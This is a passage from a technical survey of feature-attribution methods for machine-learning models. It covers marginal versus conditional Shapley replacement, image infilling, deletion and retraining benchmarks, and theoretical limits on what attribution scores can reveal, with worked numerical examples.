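Marginal replacement can preserve some correlations. If two features are removed, their replacement values can both come from the same data point, so they are consistent with each other, though they may not be consistent with the features that stay.

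Baseline Shapley works the same way but replaces removed features with values from one fixed baseline. With either kind of averaging, we add the features in every possible order and give each feature its average effect on v. Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional replacement agree only if the features are independent.

The software package SHAP made these scores popular, and its history shows how easily conditional and marginal replacement are confused. In 2017 its inventors, Lundberg and Lee, defined removal as conditional replacement. Because that is hard to compute, they assumed independent features and used marginal replacement as an approximation. Later researchers tried to improve the approximation, while Janzing and colleagues argued that removal should have been defined as marginal replacement in the first place.

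### A model that ignores one of its features

A simple example of the disagreement is f(x1, x2) = x1, evaluated at the input (1, 1). Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

Only one quantity takes any work. If we keep x2 = 1 and remove x1, conditional replacement needs the average of x1 among cases with x2 = 1. For normal variables this is

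mean of x1 + (covariance / variance of x2) · (x2 − mean of x2) = 0 + 0.8 · 1 = 0.8.

Marginal replacement uses the overall mean of x1, which is 0. The other values follow directly:

| Features kept | v, marginal | v, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal replacement, adding x1 raises v by 1 in either order and adding x2 changes nothing, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). Expected gradients gives the same result, because the slope for x2 is zero everywhere.

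Under conditional replacement the order matters. If x1 comes first, it gets 1 and x2 gets 0. If x2 comes first, it gets 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for x1. The averages are

x1: (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6

x2: (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4.

The function never uses x2, so x2's score of 0.4 violates Sensitivity(b). With a correlation of −0.8, the scores would be (1.4, −0.4), and x2 would appear to lower the output. With a correlation of 0.8 and the input (0, 1), the output equals its average, but the scores are (−0.4, 0.4).

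Janzing and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the axiom, because Shapley values are guaranteed to satisfy it for v, not for f. Keeping x2 changes v, because knowing x2 helps to predict x1. The guarantee carries over to the model only if the method of removal doesn't use the kept features to predict the removed ones.

### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing and colleagues base their case for marginal replacement on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Someone who observes that x1 is 1 learns something about x2, but typing a 1 into the model's first input gives no information about x2 and doesn't change it. In causal terms, setting an input is an intervention. Marginal replacement therefore draws the other inputs from their ordinary distribution, without conditioning on the value that was set.

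Janzing and colleagues argue that the explanation doesn't require knowing the true causal relations between, say, age and employment, which nobody knows. They separate a person's real features from the numbers that enter the algorithm, and the explanation concerns only the technical system that turns those numbers into an output. Inputs certainly cause the output of a program. Entering a different age into the bank's model may change its output, even though the applicant's real age stays the same.

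They also tested both kinds of replacement on linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In one experiment, they repeatedly picked four measurements at random from a smartphone dataset on human movement and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. Over 1,000 runs, marginal replacement came much closer to the assumed true contributions. This result was almost inevitable, because marginal replacement in a linear model gives exactly that formula. The experiment does show how far conditional scores can differ from marginal ones on real data, but the case for marginal replacement still depends on the argument about interventions.

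Sundararajan and Najmi also object that some versions of the Shapley value give credit to features the model doesn't refer to, so they side with Janzing and colleagues against conditional replacement. A well-known theorem shows that the Shapley value is the only method with certain good properties, but they point out that this can't settle which version to use, because v can be defined in many ways that give very different results. They propose baseline Shapley, which again requires choosing a single baseline.

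### The case for conditional replacement

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal replacement combines feature values from different data points and runs the model on the result. This can produce inputs that never occurred in training, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, so training has not constrained the model's output for them. Frye and colleagues call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem.

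A small change to the worked example shows how serious the problem can be. Suppose the model returns 100 whenever x1 exceeds x2 by at least 3, and x1 otherwise, as before. With a correlation of 0.8, this affects about one data point in a million, so ordinary tests would not reveal it. But if we keep x1 = 1 and draw x2 from all the data, x2 is −2 or below about 2.3% of the time, and the model then returns 100. The marginal scores at (1, 1) change from (1, 0) to about (2.1, −1.1), while the conditional scores stay at (0.6, 0.4) to within a thousandth.

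#### Outliers

Frye and colleagues built a test case with a known right answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In an ordinary point, all the features are noisy readings of the same hidden bit, so they are all near 0 or all near 1. In an outlier, which makes up 1% of the data, the first five features are near the opposite value from the other 15. An outlier detector learned to separate outliers from ordinary points perfectly. A good explanation of an outlier should therefore give the five highest scores to the first five features.

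Marginal replacement failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds when it had the most. Conditional replacement failed far less often. When marginal replacement keeps half the features of an ordinary point near 1, it fills in the rest from a random data point. About half the time, the new values are near 0, so the result looks like an outlier, and the method ends up measuring a feature's importance by comparison with outliers it created.

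This objection is harder to dismiss than the general complaint about strange inputs. The marginal scores still correctly describe what the detector does under the intervention, but the intervention doesn't help explain why this point stands out from normal data.

#### A hidden use of sex

If two features are always equal, the models f = x1 and f = x2 give the same output for every real case. At the input (1, 1), if the mean is 0, marginal replacement gives the attributions (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second, while conditional replacement gives (1/2, 1/2) for both. Frye and colleagues point out that a developer can exploit this to conceal which features a model uses.

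In one experiment, a network was trained on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It was then trained further with a penalty on any change in output when the recorded sex is switched and everything else stays the same. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for over 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its marginal score for sex dropped to zero, but its conditional scores were similar to those of the original.

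The zero is correct for the input labelled "sex", but it is misleading for an auditor, since the model can recover much of the same information from other inputs and treats men and women nearly as before. Conditional scores aren't enough for an audit either. If x1 in the worked example is the number of hours worked and x2 is sex, the model uses only the hours, yet sex gets a score of 0.4. An auditor can't tell from that score whether the model uses hours as a stand-in for sex or because they predict income.

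#### The value of information

Frye and colleagues also explain what conditional scores mean. If a classifier has learned the true probabilities, v(S) under conditional replacement is the probability of the class given only the features in S, so the scores measure how much each feature helps to predict the label.

They checked this on a survey of drug use, using ten yes-or-no features to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed each feature's average effect on accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the single full model but not with its marginal scores. On data about abalone, a kind of shellfish, marginal replacement gave one body measurement a large negative share of the model's accuracy. The measurements are tightly correlated, so many of the inputs it created combined measurements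 that no real animal could have.

### Which question the scores answer

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) presents the choice between marginal and conditional scores as a choice between describing the model and describing the data. Suppose that x1 and x2 in the worked example are readings from two sensors. An engineer who wants to know which sensor's failure would change the output needs the marginal scores, (1, 0), because the output would stay the same if the second sensor broke. A scientist who wants to know which readings carry information about the quantity needs something like the conditional scores, because x2 alone would give a fair estimate of x1. Using scores for the wrong purpose can lead to mistakes, such as replacing the second sensor because of its conditional score in the hope of improving the model's output.

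*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that applying the Shapley value to features introduces mathematical properties that may not match what we expect from an explanation, and that the results fall short of what people want explanations to do. It advises against using these explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

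The worked example supports some of this scepticism. If we add a third feature that is an exact copy of x2, the conditional scores change from (0.6, 0.4) to about (0.47, 0.27, 0.27). Together, x2 and its copy now get more credit than x1, although the model ignores both and the copy adds no information. Marginal scores stay at (1, 0, 0), but they can depend heavily on cases that practically never occur, as the rule that returned 100 showed. Averaging over orders does not stop conditional scores from crediting features the model ignores, or marginal scores from depending on such cases.

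Occasionally a feature can really be absent, so the dispute doesn't arise. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) studies models that predict where a pedestrian or vehicle will go next. These models represent the surrounding people and vehicles as points in a network, with a link for each possible influence. The paper removes a neighbour by cutting the link, which has the same effect as leaving that neighbour out of the scene. It still needs a baseline for the past movement of the target itself, and uses a target that stands still.

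They found that on three standard benchmarks the models made practically no use of neighbours, contrary to their developers' claims. On sports data, where players react to one another more, the models did use them to some extent. Scenes with fewer people are normal inputs, so strange replacement values can't explain this result.

### Filling in part of an image

Pixels can't be absent in this way, but their surroundings say a lot about them. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, use this to apply conditional replacement to images. Their method slides a window over the picture, much as ordinary occlusion does:

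1. Select a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and the 14 by 14 square around it.
2. Draw ten random fillings for the patch that fit the border of surrounding pixels.
3. Run the classifier on each version and average the probability of the class.
4. Compare this average with the original probability and credit the difference to all pixels in the patch.
5. Move the patch and repeat. A pixel's final score is its average over all the patches that covered it.

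They compare probabilities by their log odds. If p is the probability with the original patch and q the average with the fillings, the score is

log2(p / (1 − p)) − log2(q / (1 − q)).

A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.60 gives a score of 3.7. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 gives 3.3, although the probability barely changes, because the odds drop from 999 to 99. Using log odds thus undoes the way the softmax flattens out for confident predictions. Log odds are infinite at a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so Zintgraf and colleagues first move all probabilities slightly away from those values.

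They sample the fillings by treating the pixel values in a 14 by 14 square as jointly normal, with the same distribution everywhere in the image. The formula that gave 0.8 in the worked example then applies, with the 288 border values in place of x2 and the 300 missing values in place of x1. Such a model can continue a smooth colour gradient across the missing region, but it can't produce an eye because it captures only how pairs of values vary together.

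Zintgraf and colleagues judged their maps by eye. In the examples they show, the maps concentrate more on the object than those made with marginal replacement, which takes the patch from the same position in other images. Marginal replacement also gave high scores to parts of a saxophone that are easy to predict from neighboring pixels. For a cockatoo, the face counted as evidence for the correct class and parts of the body as evidence against it, perhaps because a white body also fits the classifier's second choice, a white wolf.

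The method is slow. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the patch has about 46,000 positions, and ten fillings per position require about 460,000 runs. Zintgraf and colleagues report 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

#### The filler is part of the explanation

Under conditional replacement, a patch scores high only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its surroundings. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that a better generative model would lower the scores of predictable pixels further, and they regard this as an improvement.

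A more realistic filler is an improvement only for some purposes. Suppose that a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.95 for "cat", and that this drops to 0.60 without one of the ears. A crude filler replaces the ear with a blur, and the patch scores 3.7. A better filler uses the rest of the head to draw a convincing ear nine times out of ten. The average probability is then 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.60 = 0.915, and the score drops to 0.8, although the photograph and the classifier are the same. A filler that always restored the ear would give it a score of about zero, even if the classifier used nothing else.

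The earlier dispute arises here too, with the ear as x1 and the rest of the head as x2. The low score correctly reflects how little information the ear adds to the rest of the picture, but it doesn't mean that the classifier can do without the ear.

### Learned fillers

In 2019, Chang and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues proposed explaining image classifiers with learned generative models instead of simple fillings. Frye and colleagues then developed a version for general data. They train one network to compress each example into a few numbers, of which 16 are enough for handwritten digits, and to reconstruct the example from them. A second network predicts these numbers from the visible features alone, and the first uses them to reconstruct the missing features. Unlike the normal distribution of Zintgraf and colleagues, this model can use the whole image and learn that a certain curve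 usually belongs to a 3.

They also found a way to do without fillings. Since Shapley values need only v(S), one can train a second network g to predict the original model's output from the visible features, by minimising the average of

(f(x) − g(x_S))².

The best possible g is exactly the conditional average. Frye and colleagues measured this squared error for each approach, so lower values are better:

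| Data | Marginal replacement | Generative filler | Direct prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The error can't be zero, because the visible features don't fully determine the output. For the drug data, the lowest achievable error is 0.0436. Direct prediction nearly reaches it, and needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model as the generative filler. For the digits, the conditional maps showed the pen strokes clearly, while the marginal maps were fainter and more spread out.

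The table measures how well each approach estimates the conditional average. Marginal replacement isn't designed to minimise the error in that estimate, so the table can't be evidence that the conditional average is the right thing to estimate.

Direct prediction is also harder to check. A user can look at the pictures from a generative filler and notice that it draws every missing ear as a blur, but the second network returns only a number. It also needs retraining for every model, whereas one generative filler can serve any number of models trained on the same data.

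Both approaches make the explanation depend on another trained network, whose mistakes affect the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still say that defining v is often the most consequential choice in Shapley attribution. With a learned filler, that choice includes the filler's architecture and training data, so a study should name both and show a few fillings beside the heatmap.

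## Testing attributions with further perturbations

When two maps of the same photograph disagree, most experiments to decide between them change the input again and check whether the attribution predicted the effect. The experimenter must therefore choose a perturbation, and this choice can determine the result in advance.

In the house model, the cold day's attributions relative to a still day at 20 degrees are 4.5 kilowatts for temperature and 0.5 for wind. Relative to an input of zeros, they are −1.5 and 0.5. A test that sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in output gets exactly −1.5 and 0.5, so the zero-baseline attributions match it and the others look badly wrong. If the test instead changes the temperature to 20 degrees and the wind to zero, again one at a time, the first set matches and the zero-baseline set looks wrong. Both sets are correct and the model is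 linear, so the disagreement comes entirely from the baselines. The same problem arose in the porch light example, where each ranking scored better when the test used its own baseline.

### Sensitivity-n

The result of a test also depends on how many features it removes at once. Ancona and colleagues define a property for each number n. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

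sum of the scores in S = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to 0).

Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. When n is the total number of features, Sensitivity-n is the same as completeness with a zero baseline, which integrated gradients (IG) satisfy.

No attribution can satisfy both for the smoke-detector function g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1·x2 at (1, 1):

- For n = 1, setting x1 to zero leaves the output at 1, so x1 must score 0. The same holds for x2.
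- For n = 2, setting both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two scores must add up to 1.

No two numbers meet these conditions, so no method of computing the scores can satisfy them. The same conflict arises at every point (a, b) where neither feature is zero. The condition for n = 1 requires the scores a(1 − b) and b(1 − a), which add up to a + b − 2ab, while the condition for n = 2 requires a total of a + b − ab. These totals differ by ab.

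Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. Their intuition is that one number per feature is too few to describe interactions. For g, a third number, assigned to the pair of detectors, would be enough. If each detector scores 1 and the pair scores −1, the scores correctly predict a drop of 1 − 1 = 0 when one detector is removed and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when both are.

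Since no method can pass the full test, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of n features, zeroed the features in each set, and computed the correlation between the drop in output and the sum of those features' scores. They averaged this correlation over 1,000 inputs per dataset and varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features. The models included several networks for handwritten digits, two for photographs and two for film reviews.

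Occlusion-1 was best at identifying the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. IG and DeepLIFT did better for larger sets of features. On a very shallow network for film reviews, all methods gave the same results and the correlation was maximal for almost every n, because each word contributed almost independently of the others. On the large image classifier Inception v3, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of the effect wrong.

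The picture of the digit 0, where IG gave high scores to the empty middle and Occlusion-1 did not, shows why the number of features removed matters. A person might prefer the IG map, since a hole in the middle is good evidence for a zero. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one at a time in the order given by each map. Removing a pixel meant setting its value to 0, which was a mid-grey, so removing pixels from the middle filled the hole with grey. At first, the pixels chosen by Occlusion-1 changed the output faster, but after about 20 pixels, those chosen by IG had the larger effect. This is probably because the pixels in the hole are redundant, so changing one has little effect while its neighbours are still empty, but changing many of them matters.

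The correlation ignores scale, so scores that are all ten times too large get the same result as correct ones. Random sets of pixels are scattered over the picture and rarely cover a whole object, such as an ear. The experiment always sets removed features to zero, so it can't show how well IG works with another baseline.

### Deletion curves

The digit experiment is a deletion test, in which a steep early fall in the output counts in favour of the attribution. Removing the lowest-scoring features first should keep the output high for longer. Many researchers report the area between the two curves.

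The replacement values can also cause a steep fall. In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) therefore varied the attribution method's baseline and the test's replacement values separately. They explained small neural networks on one synthetic and four real tabular datasets, using IG and two ways of estimating Shapley values. To remove a feature, they replaced its value with the feature's median, a random value from the training data, or the most distant possible value.

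They also added three checks. The first is a model trained on shuffled labels, which has learned nothing useful. If a curve drops below that model's performance, something other than lost information is probably responsible. The second is a set of four random noise features, whose positions in the ranking show where the scores stop meaning much. The third is a curve for features removed in random order, which shows the result to expect from an uninformative ranking.

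With the most distant values, performance on the synthetic data collapsed within the first 15% of features and soon fell below that of the model trained on shuffled labels. The curves for the median and random values stayed above that level. Anyone who looked only at how steeply performance fell with the most distant values would have concluded that the explanations were excellent.

The method's baseline mattered too. Hameed and colleagues measured how far each curve lay below the one for random order, so larger areas are better:

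| Baseline of the method | Separate ranking for each input | One ranking for the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five most similar examples | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| Median | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| Sample of the training data | 0.195 | 0.111 |
| Sample of the opposite class | 0.229 | 0.112 |

The opposite-class baseline did best, but the deletion test favours it. The test measures how quickly a classifier's predictions go wrong, and a contrast with the opposite class picks out the features that separate the classes. The baseline of similar examples came last, but it is still the one needed by someone who wants to know how a loan applicant differs from very similar applicants.

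Hameed and colleagues also had to change the procedure for categories such as occupation. Networks usually receive a category as a row of zeros with a single 1. Replacing these numbers one by one can produce an input that describes a person with two occupations or none, so the researchers add up the scores for the row and replace the whole row at once.

### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues (2019) deal with strange inputs by retraining the model. In their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they replaced a share of the highest-scoring pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean value, trained a ResNet-50 network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Because the network was trained on images with replaced pixels, missingness bias no longer explains a drop in accuracy. According to Hameed and colleagues, this was the reason for retraining.

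ROAR tests a different network from the one the attribution explains. Suppose two features are equal in every training example and the original model is f = x1. A correct attribution gives all the credit to x1. If we remove x1 and retrain, the new model can use x2 and be just as accurate, so x1 appears not to matter. That conclusion is reasonable about the information in the data but wrong about the original model. Conditional and marginal replacement differ in the same way.

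Retraining can also give a good map a poor score. If a map marks exactly the pen strokes of a digit and the test paints them grey, the grey marks keep the digit's shape, and the retrained network can learn to recognise it. Hameed and colleagues add that there is no consensus on how to interpret explanations from retrained models. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since comparing five methods at five levels of removal requires 25 training runs.

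### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues leave the perturbation open. Their infidelity, introduced in the first section, is the average squared error when the scores predict the model's response to perturbations that the tester supplies. For x² at x = 3, take two of the scores from that section, 6 from a vanishing step and 3 from the full step to zero. Their squared errors depend on the size of the step that the tester uses:

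| Score | Error for a step of 0.1 | Error for a step of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 81 |
| 3 | 0.0841 | 0 |

For a step of 0.1, the output falls by 9 − 8.41 = 0.59, while a score of 6 predicts 0.6 and a score of 3 predicts 0.3. Infidelity can therefore test both local and global attributions if the tester chooses suitable perturbations and reports them. However, a researcher who wants a particular method to do best can also choose perturbations that favor it.

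With many features, the tester usually has to draw perturbations at random, so the result is an estimate. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) found that on medical images the uncertainty of the estimate was often as large as the differences between methods, unless they drew hundreds of perturbations per image.

### A deletion test for local attributions

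Iselborn and colleagues looked for a test of local attributions that needs no random draws. They started from the ordinary deletion test, which scores the gradient unfairly. The house model's slopes are −0.3 for temperature and 0.1 for wind. The test ranks them from highest to lowest, so it replaces wind first with its value on the still day, which lowers the output by only 0.5 kilowatts. Replacing temperature first would have lowered it by 4.5 kilowatts, because the replacement warms the day by 15 degrees and warming lowers the heat demand. The gradient therefore gets a poor score, although both slopes are exactly right.

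They also prove, more generally, that if a method satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n and its ranking stays consistent as features are removed, no other ranking does better in the deletion test. For a linear model, the result applies to IG and DeepLIFT but not to the plain gradient. In their experiments on linear models, the gradient did about as well as random scores in the deletion test.

Their alternative, Directed Prediction Change, multiplies each change in output by the sign of the feature's score and the sign of the feature's movement. The temperature has a negative slope and moves up, while the wind has a positive slope and moves down, so each movement should lower the output. Both predictions are correct, and both now count in the gradient's favour.

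They tested seven attribution methods with 4,744 combinations of settings. LIME accounts for most of these, with 729 settings for each of two loan repayment models and 1,536 for each of two skin lesion classifiers. Each task had one linear model and one deep network. The loan data had 8,290 applicants with 20 features, and the skin data had 77,227 images.

On the linear models, the gradient scored best under the new test but not under the ordinary deletion test. IG scored better without the multiplication by displacement under the new test and better with it under the ordinary one, though this effect was weaker on images. On the linear loan model, one baseline method often scored worse than random. The new test is therefore no more neutral than the ordinary one, and Iselborn and colleagues recommend using both, each for the kind of attribution it suits.

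Iselborn and colleagues checked the new test by comparing it with infidelity under small random noise. Good attributions have low infidelity but a high score in the new test, so a negative correlation means the two measures agree. With LIME excluded, the rank correlations for the four models were between −0.42 and −0.71. For LIME's settings, they were −0.83 on the linear loan model and −0.64 on the deep skin network, but −0.07 on the linear skin model and +0.70 on the deep loan network. Iselborn and colleagues blame the last two results on infidelity, whose values lay very close together and included outliers. But the right attributions aren't known, so these results could just as well be evidence against the new test.

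The new test needs 40 runs of the model per image, compared with 640 for infidelity, and was about eight times as fast on average. But it still replaces features with their mean, which can be a large change, and checks whether a local slope predicted the effect. For 3x − 2x² at x = 1, the slope is −1, so a small decrease in x raises the output. If the mean is 0, replacing x with it lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the test marks the correct slope as wrong. Iselborn and colleagues suggest trying smaller perturbations in future work.

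### A system with known equations

One can avoid test perturbations if the correct slopes are known. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of fluid convection that is famous for its chaotic behaviour. Three numbers describe its state, and they change over time according to

dx/dt = 10·(y − x)

dy/dt = x·(28 − z) − y

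dz/dt = x·y − (8/3)·z.

They trained a small neural network to predict the state a quarter of a time unit ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance on held-out data. They then used the equations alone to calculate how the true future state responds to small changes in the present one, which gave them a reference for the gradient. They multiplied these true slopes by the state to get a reference for gradient × input, and integrated them along a path from a baseline to get one for IG.

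They compared seven methods with each reference at 500 points. Each method agreed best with the reference for its own family:

| Measure of agreement | Matching reference | Other references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of signs that agree | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation of magnitudes | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The magnitudes in the table exclude one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. This variant passes back only positive contributions and agreed less well with its reference. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the families measure different things and don't approximate a single true explanation.

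The high values in the middle column are partly guaranteed. The reference for IG is the IG formula applied to the equations, so IG has to agree with it if the network has learned the right slopes. The study therefore can't show that IG divides the credit correctly. It is a better test of the network, because the computed gradient is exact for the network and can differ from its reference only if the network responds differently from the real system.

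These disagreements were largest where the network forecast best. Higgs and colleagues measured how unevenly the system stretches small changes in different directions. Where the stretching was more uneven, the forecasts were somewhat worse (a rank correlation of 0.23 with forecast error), but for six of the seven methods the attributions were closer to their references (correlations of −0.46 to −0.80 with attribution error). They explain that small errors grow slowly in stable regions, so a network can have the wrong slopes there and still forecast well. A scientist who wants to learn about the weather from a network's attributions therefore can't assume they are right because the forecasts are accurate.

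The approach depends on having exact equations and only three variables. As Higgs and colleagues point out, the equations in real weather models are approximations, so the references would also be approximate. There are no such equations for photographs or loan applications.

### No method fits every neighbourhood

Two theoretical results suggest that better tests won't produce an overall winner. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight attribution methods as ways of fitting a simple function, usually a linear one, to the model. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, meaning the set of changed inputs on which the simple function should match the model:

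| Method | Changed inputs |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus noise of a fixed size |
| Gradient × input | Input multiplied by a factor just below 1 |
| IG from zero | Input multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 1 |
| Occlusion | Input with features switched one at a time |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Input with random sets of features switched off |

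The eighth method, C-LIME, uses the same noise as SmoothGrad but fits the model's outputs instead of its gradients. Han and colleagues describe all eight methods as "local function approximation", although the neighbourhood of IG extends to the baseline. DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation fall outside this framework.

Their no-free-lunch theorem is that no single explanation is accurate on every neighbourhood if the simple functions can't reproduce the model. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple function can achieve over all inputs. Any explanation we choose has an error of at least d at some input, so it is inaccurate on a neighbourhood chosen to contain that input.

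For the function x² with x between 0 and 3, d is 1.125 if we measure the absolute error. The line 3x − 1.125 achieves this, and every other straight line has a larger error somewhere. The tangent at x = 3, which is 6x − 9, is off by only 0.01 at x = 2.9 but by 9 at x = 0. The line 3x − 1.125 reaches its maximum error of 1.125 at x = 3, the input we wanted to explain.

The theorem assumes very little about the model or the neighbourhoods, which also limits what it shows. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may be of no interest, such as outdoor temperatures of 100 degrees in the house model. Some methods can still be better than others, because once the neighbourhood and the measure of error are fixed, there is a best fit, and other explanations can be plainly worse. If the model is one of the simple functions, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues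 propose as a minimum requirement that a method be able to recover the model in this case.

A user can also allow richer explanations. For g, adding a product term to the linear function makes the fit exact, but gives the user a third number to interpret. The extra score for the pair in the Sensitivity-n example is the same remedy.

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) see the common framework as useful in practice because it helps explain why methods disagree about the same prediction, and because a result proved for the framework applies to every method in it.

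### Questions on which attributions do no better than guessing

In the theorem mentioned in the section on completeness, Bilodeau and colleagues treat what a user infers from attribution scores as a hypothesis test. The user decides between two claims about the model, for example that a slightly higher credit score would raise the output or that it would lower it. A good rule for deciding should be right with high probability whichever claim is true, and for every model that fits the claim.

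In the earlier example with one feature, every complete method gives both x and 3x − 2x² a score of 1, although the first function rises at the input and the second falls. Suppose a rule answers "falling" with probability p, and "rising" otherwise, whenever the score is 1. It is right about 3x − 2x² with probability p and about x with probability 1 − p. Its average accuracy over the two functions is therefore 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

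To generalise this, Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions besides completeness and linearity:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline has at least some of its values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and continue in many different straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

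One can then keep the model's behaviour near the input fixed and change the function further away so that its output at the baseline gives any desired score. Linearity extends the argument to many features. In a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function, and completeness sets that score to the function's value at the input minus its average over the baseline. Two models can therefore have the same scores but behave in opposite ways near the input, or behave identically there and have different scores. Shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't help, because the scores still depend on the distant baseline.

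Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. This is too loose, because IG satisfies both completeness and linearity. The theorem is about what we then cannot learn from its scores.

The theorem requires a rule to work for every model in the class, including models built to fool it. Real networks aren't built that way, an objection Bilodeau and colleagues address with the averages and experiments described earlier. A user may also know something about the model that rules out the bad cases. If a bank has built its model so that the output either always rises or always falls with the credit score, a positive IG score for an applicant whose credit score is above the baseline does show that the output rises. The theorem doesn't apply to this case because the class of models is no longer rich enough.

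The theorem also does not apply to linear models, and the gradient still describes how the output responds to infinitesimal changes. For larger changes, one can run the model directly, for example by raising an applicant's credit score by 10, 20 and 30 points and looking at the three outputs. Testing every pixel of a photograph and every combination of pixels this way would take far too many runs, so an attribution may still help in choosing which changes to try.

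Another limit appears when developers retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Here "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up to a total. Suppose again that x1 and x2 are nearly equal in the data. One training run may produce f = x1 and another f = x2, with the same accuracy. A faithful ranking puts x1 first for one model and x2 first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same across both runs must be wrong about one of them. The proof assumes only that such equally good but conflicting models exist. A computer has formally checked the proof's logic, but not whether the assumption holds for a particular dataset. A developer who wants a ranking that stays the same after retraining can report the two features as tied.
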